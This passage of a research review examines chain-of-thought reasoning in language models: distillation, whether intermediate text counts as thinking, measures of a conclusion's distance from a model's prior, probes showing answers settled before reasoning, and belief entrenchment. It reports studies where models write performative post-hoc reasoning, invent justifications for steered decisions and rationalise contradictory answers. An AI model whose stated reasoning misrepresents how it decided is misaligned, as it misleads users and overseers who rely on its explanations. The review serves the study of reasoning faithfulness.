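This fits the failure of the Llama hybrid. If the base model doesn't backtrack in response to the signal, supplying it at the right moment won't help. It also suggests that training connects existing parts of the model in a new way, which is more than leaving one system unchanged but less than adding a second.

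The direction is only part of the mechanism. Ward and colleagues found that the model sometimes backtracked without it, and that it was sometimes present when the model didn't backtrack. They studied only this one pair of models. Random noise also made the reasoning model write "wait" more often, though the steering vector had a larger effect.

### Building two systems on purpose

If reasoning benefits from a separate system, a model with two networks should outperform a model with one. Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a two-network model in *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*. A base network, in the role of System 1, reads and writes the text. A second network, the coprocessor, reads the base's stored internal activity and sends back a few vectors, which the base uses to predict what comes next. These vectors replace a written chain of thought.

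The crucial comparison was with a single network that had the same number of extra vectors but no coprocessor. The best two-network version, which trained both networks together, had about twice as many weights as the single network.

| Test | GPT-2, one network | GPT-2, two networks | Qwen-3, one network | Qwen-3, two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 26.5% | 31.5% | 38.5% | 38.6% |
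| ProsQA (logic puzzles) | 97.7% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Average of five general tests | 48.1% | 48.5% | 40.7% | 49.4% |

On the reasoning tests, the single network scored close to the pair, except on school maths with GPT-2, where the gap was five points. The pair's largest lead was on the general tests with Qwen-3, but that lead is hard to interpret because further training had lowered Qwen-3's scores even without a coprocessor. Coda-Forno and colleagues also report that a single network with as many weights as the pair did better than the pair.

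The coprocessor's vectors didn't specialise, either. After general training, the directions that captured one vector's variation also captured about 99% of the variation in the others. Penalising this overlap raised accuracy on a number puzzle from 51.1% to 62.6% with 16 vectors, but made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. So specialisation can help with some reasoning, but ordinary next-token training doesn't seem to favour it. The networks were tiny by current standards, with 124 million and 600 million parameters, and a larger coprocessor might behave differently.

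In *AI Mental Models*, Anthony (2026) got a similar result from a network with just 635 parameters. The network had separate paths for intuition and deliberation, and it predicted how people's answers to 64 syllogisms would be distributed. On syllogisms it hadn't seen, the deliberation path's predictions correlated at 0.82 with people's answers, compared with 0.73 for the intuition path. An ordinary single network reached 0.71, but the deliberation path's lead over it could be chance (p = .19). Anthony also made the intuition path weak on purpose, giving it 165 parameters and the deliberation path 470, which probably accounts for some of the difference between the two paths.

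### Turning slow reasoning into direct answers

With practice, people can do quickly what they once had to work out. Someone driving to a new job plans each turn, but after a few months hardly thinks about the route. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2024) tried to give a language model the equivalent of practice. They had Llama 2 solve problems slowly, writing intermediate text before each answer. On tasks with a single right answer, the model solved each problem several times, and they kept the answer only if most attempts agreed. They then threw away the intermediate text and trained the same model to give the answer directly.

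| Task | Direct answer before training | Slow method | Direct answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the last letters of two words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Track a coin through a series of flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia with a user's opinion added | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |

On two of the tasks, the trained model did better than the slow method it had learned from. Voting over several attempts explains part of this. On the letter task, accuracy after training was 87.5% without the vote and 98% with it. The model also reached 69.5% when trained on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, so some of the gain did not come from slow reasoning.

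The method failed on complex maths problems that needed a chain of thought. Yu and colleagues compare these problems with tasks that people can't do without deliberating. But which problems need a chain of thought depends on the model's training. Greenblatt found that later models answer some competition problems immediately, so a problem that requires a chain of thought in one model may not require it in the next.

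This makes it hard to assign a kind of problem to System 1 or System 2, since the same architecture can handle it either way, depending on its training. Some people's fast answers also improved during the two-response experiment, as they worked through the problems, whereas Llama 2 improved only after engineers had collected its answers and retrained it.

### Is "thinking" the wrong word?

All these comparisons treat the text before an answer as something like thought. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this wishful and argue that it gives people false confidence in what models produce. They prefer to call the text "intermediate tokens".

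Their main evidence comes from small transformers trained to find paths through mazes. The training examples included every step taken by A*, a standard search algorithm, so the researchers could check by machine whether the steps a model wrote were valid. The models often wrote invalid steps followed by a correct path. The researchers then trained models on examples whose steps came from a different maze. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose, and it dropped only when the training set mixed matching and mismatched steps. A consistent format seemed to matter more than the content of the steps.

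The length of the text was also misleading. A model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long sequences for an empty grid, where the path is obvious. In an experiment, users who saw a model's chain of thought, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept a wrong answer.

Kambhampati and colleagues don't deny that intermediate tokens improve performance, and *Beyond Semantics* (2025), which reports maze experiments of this kind, says the same. They suggest treating the tokens as an addition A to the prompt T that raises the chance of success:

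P(model solves T given T + A) > P(model solves T given T alone)

Nothing in this inequality requires A to make sense to a reader.

*State over Tokens* (2025) replies that the word "thinking" combines two separate claims. It agrees that the text does not faithfully explain how the model reached its answer, but holds that the tokens are an important part of the process because they store the state that the next pass starts from. For example, a model may need the intermediate figure 1,410 to finish a longer multiplication, even though the figure doesn't show how the network multiplied 47 by 30.

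The experiments on tokens as program variables support this reply, since changing a stored value changed the answer. They are also compatible with the maze results, because a small transformer trained on mismatched steps gains nothing from using their content, while a model that has learned to multiply in stages needs the partial products. The maze experiments show that meaningless intermediate text can help, but not how often large reasoning models write such text.

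Better experiments would hold the amount of computation fixed and vary only the content of the reasoning. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes comparing a model's own chain of thought with a correct one, a slightly corrupted one and an irrelevant one of the same length. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) adds that the answer shouldn't be fixed in the model's internal activity before the relevant step appears. Researchers can check this by using probes to try to read the answer early.

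Kambhampati and colleagues' argument about DeepSeek's "aha moment" is weaker. They argue that the word can't mark a change inside the model, because the pass after "aha" differs from the one before only by one extra token. But Ward and colleagues found internal activity several tokens before "wait", and amplifying it produced more backtracking. In that model, at least, the word followed a change already under way. The change need not resemble human surprise, and Ward and colleagues could not say what the signal represents.

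## How can the distance between a conclusion and a model's prior be measured?

A conclusion can be far from a model's immediate answer but close to what its base model would write, or to what is common or believed in its training text. Anyone who claims that reasoning moves models away from their priors therefore needs to specify which prior they mean.

| Prior | A conclusion is far from it when | Yardstick | Experiment |
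|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | the model gave it little probability before writing anything | surprisal, Kullback–Leibler divergence | make the model answer before its chain of thought and again after it |
| Base model's outputs | the base model would almost never write it, or the reasoning behind it | success in many attempts, perplexity | sample the base model repeatedly, or have it score the trained model's text |
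| Training text | the text rarely contains it, or its writers thought it false | frequency, recorded opinion | compare common and rare versions of a task, or a result with what the field had assumed |

### Distance from the immediate answer

Suppose a model answers the bat-and-ball problem with these probabilities, which are invented:

| | 10 cents | 5 cents | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
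| After reasoning | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The surprisal of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p, measured in bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. Under the immediate distribution, 10 cents has a surprisal of 0.3 bits, while 5 cents, with a probability of 0.15, has a surprisal of about 2.7 bits.

Surprisal concerns a single answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the whole distributions, by taking the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability for each answer and averaging with the new probabilities as weights:

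D(after ‖ before) = Σ after(a) × log₂ [after(a) / before(a)]
= 0.02 × log₂(0.02/0.80) + 0.97 × log₂(0.97/0.15) + 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.05)
≈ −0.11 + 2.61 − 0.02
≈ 2.5 bits

The divergence would be 0 if reasoning had changed nothing, and 2.7 bits, the same as the surprisal, if reasoning had made the model certain of 5 cents.

This divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense. Swapping "before" and "after" in the example gives about 4.0 bits. The divergence is also infinite if the model ends up giving some probability to an answer that had none before. For these reasons, *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) used the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. It is the same in both directions and never exceeds 1 bit. In the example it is about 0.59 bits.

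With multiple-choice questions, researchers can read both distributions from the network. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) had five open models write a full chain of thought for each question. They then cut the chain off at each tenth of its length and had the model answer with a single letter. Accuracy was 18 to 33 percentage points higher with the full chain than with none of it, when the model answered immediately. Random tokens of the same length changed accuracy by no more than about 4 points either way, and the chain's own tokens in shuffled order added at most 11. So most of the gain in accuracy came from the chains' content, and little from their length.

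The 0.97 in the example, however, is an average over many chains. Individual chains tend to end with nearly all the probability on one answer, so the average of their separate divergences is larger than the divergence of the averaged distribution.

The immediate answer can be hard to obtain because many models reason even when told not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons of direct answers with chains of thought. In 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from writing out its working in the "direct" answer. They compared direct answers that were only requested with forced ones, for which they wrote the opening themselves and let the model add at most 16 tokens.

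On competition maths, a chain of thought improved Qwen4-Max's accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced ones. Although the model's reasoning mode was off, 79% of its requested answers ran past 16 tokens. Forcing puts a model in an unfamiliar position, and one model's answers changed unusually when the researchers began its reply, but a forced answer is much closer than a requested one to what a single pass can produce. Users can no longer switch reasoning off in three leading developers' flagship models, so any distance measured for those models depends on how the researcher produced the direct answer.

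The result also depends on whether one measures the model's top answer or its whole probability distribution. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models each other's chains of thought. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, using pairs that 100 people had labelled, often with disagreement. On one set of pairs, the choice of chain accounted for over 99% of the variation in accuracy. But it accounted for 9% of the variation in how well the models' probabilities matched the spread of human opinion, while the choice of model accounted for 83%. A chain that ends by stating its answer can determine the top choice while the model's own leanings still shape the rest of the distribution.

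### Distance from the base model

A reasoning model's immediate answer already reflects its later training, so it can't show how far that training has taken the model. For that, researchers go back to the base model. One yardstick is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Another is perplexity, which measures how well the base model predicts a text of T tokens that the trained model wrote:

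perplexity = exp[ −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | everything before it) ]

If the base model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity means the text is more like what the base model would write.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured the perplexity of solutions to two competition problems. The trained model's solutions were as predictable to the base model as the more predictable of the base model's own solutions. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) got the opposite result. The 15 correct solutions it tested, from three problems, had high perplexity under the base model. The two findings are compatible because Yue and colleagues picked their problems at random, whereas the later paper used problems that only its own trained model had solved. Both papers tested too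 few problems to show much about reinforcement learning in general.

Perplexity can also hide a decisive step, because it averages over tokens. Suppose the base model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.7, so the perplexity is 1.43. If one of those tokens had a probability of 0.0001 instead, the text would be 7,000 times less likely, but its perplexity would rise only to 1.44.

Averaging the divergence between a base model and a trained model over all positions in a text would hide most of what training changed, because reinforcement learning seems to change few tokens. *Sparse but Critical* compared base and trained models' predictions at each position in texts that the trained model had written. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions with one training method and more than 98% with another.

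"What the base model would ever produce" also needs a limit on the number of attempts. A model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every possible text some probability, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of attempts. They draw their conclusions from what base models achieve in at most a thousand or so attempts. A solution with a one-in-a-million probability per attempt has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,024 attempts, so it is practically out of reach.

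*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) defines a response as within the base model's support if its probability falls no faster than a power of its length. If the base model does little better on a response than picking tokens at random, the response is off-support, and training may need exponentially many steps to make it likely.

### Distance from the training text

Training text provides a measure that doesn't depend on any particular model. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 using two such measures, how probable the correct output is as a piece of text and how common the task is. For example, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is common on the internet, while one that shifts letters by 12 is rare, although the procedure is the same. If a model does better on the common version, familiarity is helping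 it.

A claim can appear often in texts whose writers don't believe it. Pages about the bat-and-ball problem, for example, often mention the answer 10 cents, but mainly to explain that it is wrong. Finding out what people believed takes judgement about what they asserted, or what they assumed in their own work, and no formula gives the result in bits.

In the worked example, 5 cents is far from the model's immediate answer but close to the training text, which generally gives it as the solution. It would also be close to the base model's outputs if the base model reached it fairly often. The 2.5 bits measure a move away from the model's first guess and towards the answer given by nearly everyone who has written about the problem.

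### Likely steps to an unlikely answer

A chain can end far from the immediate answer even if every step in it was likely. Suppose the algebra takes five steps, and the model gives each one a probability of 0.99 given the steps before it. The model will then complete the derivation about 95% of the time and reach an answer to which it gave a probability of only 0.15 before reasoning. So predictable steps don't show that the conclusion was the model's prior, in the sense of its immediate answer.

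Small improbabilities also add up, as in LeCun's formula. With 200 such steps, the model would complete that exact derivation only about 13% of the time. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in agents that work on a task over many turns, for example by running commands on a computer. Under the base model, the trained agent's individual actions were only slightly less likely than the base model's own, with average negative log-probabilities of 12.20 and 10.25. Over the trained agent's whole successful runs, the trained model's log-probability exceeded the base model's by about 228. If the logarithms are natural, the trained model was about 10⁹⁹ times as likely to produce such a run. The difference was only 26 for the base model's own successful runs.

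Zhu and colleagues infer that a run can be extremely unlikely even if each action in it is plausible. That is mathematically true, but their figures for single actions leave out the reasoning before each action, while their totals include it. Some of the 228 may therefore come from a change in how the model writes its reasoning. Any particular long text is improbable, even for the model that wrote it, so a tiny probability for a whole run would mean little without the comparison with the base model's own runs.

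### Moving in the wrong direction

None of these measures depends on which answer is right. If the model in the worked example had put 0.80 on 5 cents before reasoning and 0.97 on 10 cents afterward, the surprisal and the divergence would be the same.

In the experiment that cut reasoning chains into tenths, reasoning turned a correct immediate answer into a wrong one on 7% to 11% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and on 4% to 5% of those in MMLU-Pro, a broader test. More questions went from wrong to right, so accuracy still rose overall. The models also became more confident in their wrong answers, at a similar rate to their right ones. A large shift that ends in near-certainty is therefore poor evidence that the model has corrected a mistake.

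Some of the movement came from formatting rather than reasoning. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell over the last tenth of its chains, and Ballon and colleagues traced the drop to a command for drawing a box around an answer. The model wrote this command in about a quarter of its chains, and writing it made the model more likely to choose option A.

### New routes to expected conclusions

A chain of thought can also be new even when its conclusion isn't. Mathematicians often believe a conjecture for decades before anyone proves it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a statement with quite a bit of evidence but no proof. A model asked whether such a conjecture is true would probably say yes at once, because its training text favors that answer. If it then wrote a proof, its answer would hardly change, but the proof might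 be something its base model would almost never produce. If it wrote a disproof instead, both the answer and the reasoning would be far from the prior.

This kind of novelty doesn't show up in measures of the final answer, and measures of the chain can exaggerate it. For example, a model might prove a familiar theorem in an eccentric way, giving the chain high perplexity, but reach a conclusion its readers already believed.

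### Changing a belief without new evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* defines a prior as the degrees of belief someone has before acquiring new evidence. On the standard Bayesian account, the person then updates those beliefs by conditioning on the evidence, which means ruling out the possibilities it contradicts and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. A model that reasons without searching the web or running a program receives no new evidence, because it has only the question and its own text, so it may seem odd that reasoning should move it from its prior at all.

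The standard account assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues show how demanding this is with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth and follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. In probability theory, if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

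No person or computer is like that. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs logical uncertainty. Thinking can settle a digit of π, though not how an unseen coin landed, and Garrabrant and colleagues write that on questions like the π one, reasoning "can and should change our beliefs". The bat-and-ball problem is similar. The question already implies that the ball costs 5 cents, so the algebra adds no facts about the ball, and a model that initially assigns a probability of 0.80 to 10 cents hasn't worked out what the question implies.

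The expected change in a belief should still be zero. Before calculating, a sensible probability for the digit being a 7 is 10%. Over many such digits, the calculation will raise that figure to 100% about one time in ten and lower it to 0% the other nine times, so the average stays at 10%. If reasoning moves a model's probability from the answer "10 cents" to the answer "5 cents" on average over many chains, the model's immediate probabilities were wrong, and reasoning corrects them. An average shift further towards whatever a model already favoured is more worrying, and He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, devised a test for it that needs no correct answers.

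## Is the answer settled before the reasoning is written?

On easy questions, a model has often settled on its answer before it writes any reasoning. Researchers can predict the final answer from the model's internal activity at that point, and the chain of thought that follows rarely changes it. A chain written after the answer is settled is called post-hoc reasoning. It can't move the model away from its immediate answer, even if it reads like deliberation. On hard questions, the answer usually forms partway through the chain.

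### Three ways to find an early answer

The simplest method, which Ballon and colleagues used, is to cut off a chain of reasoning partway and make the model produce an answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Tamera Lanham and colleagues, 2023) had earlier done this after every sentence of the chain. If a model already gives its final answer after a tenth of the chain, the other nine-tenths didn't affect the choice. But this method forces an answer when the model might otherwise have continued comparing the options.

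A probe avoids this. It is a small classifier that researchers train to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used a very simple kind on yes-or-no questions. They recorded the activity at the last token before the chain began, averaged it separately over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and took the difference:

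w = μ_yes − μ_no

A "yes" is more likely the more closely the activity on a new question points in the direction of w. The usual measure of a probe's success is its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

A good probe shows that information about the answer is present, but the model might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use w as a steering vector and count how often the answer flips. They compare that count with the count for a random vector of the same size, since any large disturbance can change some answers.

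### Easy questions and hard ones

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes and forced answers on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read each partial chain and either name the answer reached so far or report that it was unclear. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad test that mostly requires recall, probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the chain, well before Gemini could identify the answer from the text. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, all three methods began near chance and generally improved together.

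When R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, for example, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final answer was over 90% before the first word and didn't change. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. By contrast, on a question about what a line of Python 3 prints, the probe at first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. Its prediction and the model's text changed at around the same time, once the model identified the difference between versions.

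To compare the two sets of questions, they measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose along the chain and how fast Gemini's did. A difference near zero means the text revealed the answer as fast as the internal activity did.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On hard questions, the gap almost vanished for R1, but about half of it remained for GPT-OSS. Difficulty clearly matters, though R1's results alone would overstate its effect.

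If a probe can tell when the answer is settled, a program can stop the model there. Boppana and colleagues report that this cuts token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. Their detailed results for R1 show a 68% cut on MMLU-Redux when stopping required 95% confidence, and a 50% cut on GPQA Diamond when it required only 80%. Each kept 97% of the original accuracy. The reduction therefore depends a good deal on the confidence required.

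They also looked at moments when a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They say these occur almost exclusively in chains where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, but the rates they report for R1 are less one-sided. Such moments made up 2.0% of steps in chains where the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% in the rest. A "wait" is therefore some evidence that the answer is still open, but the model sometimes writes one when the answer is already settled.

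Cox and colleagues found a similar pattern in five much smaller models that hadn't been trained as reasoning models. For Gemma 2 9B, the results were:

| Task | Accuracy of immediate answer | Accuracy after a chain | AUC of probe before the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
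| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe predicted the answer almost perfectly on tasks where a chain of thought made little difference to accuracy. It did worst on logical deduction, where the chain of thought raised accuracy by 24 points.

A model can still change an answer that a probe can already read. When Cox and colleagues replaced each model's chain with one containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, all five models changed their answers on more than half of the anachronism questions, which were among the questions where the probe did best. The models followed the misleading chain even though they could answer without one.

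### The commitment boundary

An answer can also be settled well before the reasoning ends. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut chains from three models after every sentence, forced an answer each time, and recorded the model's confidence in it, p_i. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence i* that produces the largest jump in confidence:

i* = the i for which p_i − p_{i−1} is largest

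One jump usually stood out. In gpt-oss-20b's chains on competition maths, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. Across four sets of problems, gpt-oss-20b reached its boundary 43% to 68% of the way through the chain on average, while Google's Gemma 4 26B reached its boundary 13% to 23% of the way through.

In Ballon and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose gradually along the chain, with the steepest gains in the last 40%. The two results are compatible, because averaging many chains that jump at different points gives a smooth curve.

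Scalena and colleagues kept only chains in which the immediate answer was wrong and reasoning had made the model much more confident of the right one. So in their data, reasoning had overturned the immediate answer by the time the model reached the boundary. Many chains passed through confident wrong guesses first. These averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for chains that went straight to the final answer.

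They call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed some numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains by up to 5 in either direction and forced the model to answer again.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged, numbers before the boundary altered | Answer unchanged, numbers after the boundary altered |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
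| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more. But the comparison may exaggerate the difference, because when the researchers altered the earlier numbers, they also deleted everything after the boundary, where the model might have caught the error. Altering half of the later numbers also changed more than a quarter of the answers, which is evidence against the claim that the later text has no effect.

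The boundary can also be located only after the reasoning is finished. If a model rechecks its answer and finds a mistake, the answer changes and the boundary will usually fall after the check. A check that finds no mistake counts as epiphenomenal, even though nobody knew beforehand that it would find none. On logic puzzles, stopping gpt-oss-20b when a probe indicated that it had committed to an answer saved only 6% of the tokens and cut accuracy from 97% to 86%.

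### Steering a decision

Choosing whether to use a tool is simpler than answering a science question, and models seem to make that choice very early. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Before either model had written any reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 on both tests. This early prediction matched the probe's prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, either the model changed its decision or the early prediction was wrong.

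Steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test. At the strongest setting with thinking turned on, it flipped at least 11%. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none. The models often made up reasons for the new decision. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool was a volume control, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards using a tool, it noted the same problem but concluded that it should set the volume to 100, and did so.

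This shows that a model can write a plausible chain for a decision imposed on it. It is weaker evidence that early decisions normally cause later ones, because Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding the vector while the model reasoned and answered, so the vector could have worked by changing the reasoning. On one test, steering towards tool use flipped 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with thinking on and 29% with it off, perhaps because a longer response gave the vector more tokens to act on.

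Cox and colleagues' steering experiments have the same limitation. Their vector flipped many answers, and the models sometimes made false claims to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases a model stated true facts but gave an answer that didn't follow from them, which suggests the vector could affect the answer without acting through the reasoning. In the one reasoning model they tested, probes had some success, but steering rarely changed the answer.

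### Justifying contradictory answers

A model can also write chains of thought that justify incompatible answers when nobody has interfered with it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025) gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". In each pair, one answer had to be yes and the other no.

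One pair of questions concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and in one of those runs it reasoned correctly about hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

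Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as a failure only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general lean towards yes or no on similar questions. By this strict standard, GPT-4o-mini failed on 13.49% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens on 0.04%, or two pairs. Raising Claude's budget to 64,000 tokens slightly increased its failure rate, because it invented reasons to answer yes or no to some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

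Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that reversing a question may instead change the facts a model recalls, and that those facts then determine the answer. But probes could partly predict the lean before the reasoning began, and models sometimes kept their facts fixed for one version and altered them for the other. Both explanations may be partly right. The researchers deliberately compared items with similar values, so the models may often not have known the answer, which would give a lean more influence over it.

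### Do beliefs drift the way they already lean?

Reasoning could also favour a model's first view without the answer being settled from the start. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment and designed the Martingale Score to detect it. As the example of the digit of π showed, a sensible reasoner's expected change in belief is zero, so nobody should be able to predict the direction of the change from the starting belief. The test fits a straight line:

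Δb = β₁ · b_prior + β₀ + ε

Here b_prior is the probability assigned to a statement before a step of reasoning, and Δb is the change over that step. The constant β₀ is a shift common to all beliefs, and ε is whatever the line doesn't explain. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score, which equals the covariance of Δb and b_prior divided by the variance of b_prior.

A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones. Suppose the score is 0.10, beliefs average 0.5 and the average change is zero. A belief of 0.8 then rises by 0.03 per step on average, and a belief of 0.2 falls by 0.03. Measured in bits, these changes would count as movement away from the immediate answer, although the model would only be becoming more confident in that answer.

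He et al. tested six models on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a paper. Of the three prompts they used, one gave no special instruction, one encouraged critical thinking, and one told the model to argue only for its existing belief. Of the 54 combinations that used a chain of thought, 51 had positive scores. The average score was 0.103 on the value-laden Reddit questions, 0.086 on papers and 0.037 on forecasts.

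The prompts made surprisingly little difference, with average scores ranging from 0.072 for critical thinking to 0.082 for arguing one side. All three negative scores came from the one-sided prompt, on papers. If the score measured only entrenchment, one would expect that prompt to be the least likely to produce negative scores.

### Hedging, noise and hindsight

A cautious opening could produce a positive score without any bias in the reasoning. Suppose a model is confident to degree t throughout but begins with a hedged version, b_prior = 0.5 + c(t − 0.5), where c is less than 1, and later states t plainly. Then

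Δb = t − b_prior = [(1 − c) / c] × (b_prior − 0.5)

and the score is (1 − c) / c. To get 0.103, the average on value questions, c only has to be about 0.91. A model that was 90% sure would open at 86%, and its underlying view would never change.

Accuracy can help separate the two explanations. Dropping an excessive hedge should improve predictions, while entrenchment should make them worse. On forecasts, the settings with scores further from zero also had larger errors, which suggests entrenchment. Ballon and colleagues' finding that confidence rises about as fast on wrong answers as on right ones also suggests entrenchment. But value questions, where the scores are highest, have no agreed outcome to check against, so hedging remains a possible explanation there.

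The beliefs themselves came from a judge. GPT-4o read each chain and estimated the probability of the statement after every step. Random errors in these estimates would lower the score, because a belief that the judge rates too high by chance will probably get a lower rating at the next step. If the errors are independent, with variance s², and the true beliefs have variance V, then

measured score = (β₁V − s²) / (V + s²)

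When errors make up a tenth of the total variance, a perfectly Bayesian reasoner scores −0.10. This kind of noise therefore can't explain the positive scores, and it may hide some entrenchment.

Hindsight is a more serious problem. GPT-4o saw all the steps of a chain at once, with instructions to rate each one only on what had come before it. Suppose that knowing the ending still pulled each earlier rating a fraction w of the way towards the later one. For a perfectly Bayesian reasoner whose changes in belief have variance D, the measured score would be

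w(1 − w)D / (V + w²D)

This is positive for any w between 0 and 1. For example, if w is 0.2 and the standard deviations are 0.2 for beliefs and 0.1 for changes (all invented figures), the score is 0.04, about the average that He and colleagues found for forecasts. Other models and two human raters broadly agreed with GPT-4o's ratings, but the humans did the task the same way, so they could have had the same hindsight. Showing the judge one step at a time would settle whether hindsight affected the ratings.

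The result is also weak evidence about models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. DeepSeek-R1 was the only reasoning model of the six. It was significantly less entrenched than the others, and its changes of belief were more likely to move towards the truth. The other five wrote out steps because they were prompted to, and He and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study reasoning models systematically. The scores are still reasonable evidence of a small drift in prompted chains of thought from models of 2024 and 2025.

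### Easy for which model?

Whether reasoning can still change an answer depends on how hard the question is for the model. Boppana and colleagues compared R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, probes could predict R1's answers early in the chain, but for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probes started near chance and improved mostly in the second half. As models learn to answer harder problems immediately, their chains should be post-hoc on more questions.

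Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the boundary depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task. This conflicts less than it seems to with the findings of Boppana and colleagues, because Scalena and colleagues had removed every question that the model could immediately answer correctly. Answers to those questions are the most likely to be settled from the start. On the remaining questions, a model's habits, such as how long it keeps checking, may matter more.

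Difficulty isn't quite the same as confidence, however. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers with and without a chain of thought agree mostly where the model's initial belief is strong, and a strong belief can be wrong. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Even with thinking on, the model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of runs, depending on the system prompt. One chain of thought mentioned that the car might already be parked near the car wash but never established where it was.

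Thinking occasionally helped. Of the ten correct answers in 210 runs, nine came with thinking on. In a small preliminary test, Jo used a model trained to describe another model's internal activity to check which answer Qwen3-8B favored just before it made its recommendation. The result was "walk" for five of the six correct chains tested, so in those cases the reasoning may have overturned the default only at the very end.

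## Does longer reasoning free a model from familiar patterns?

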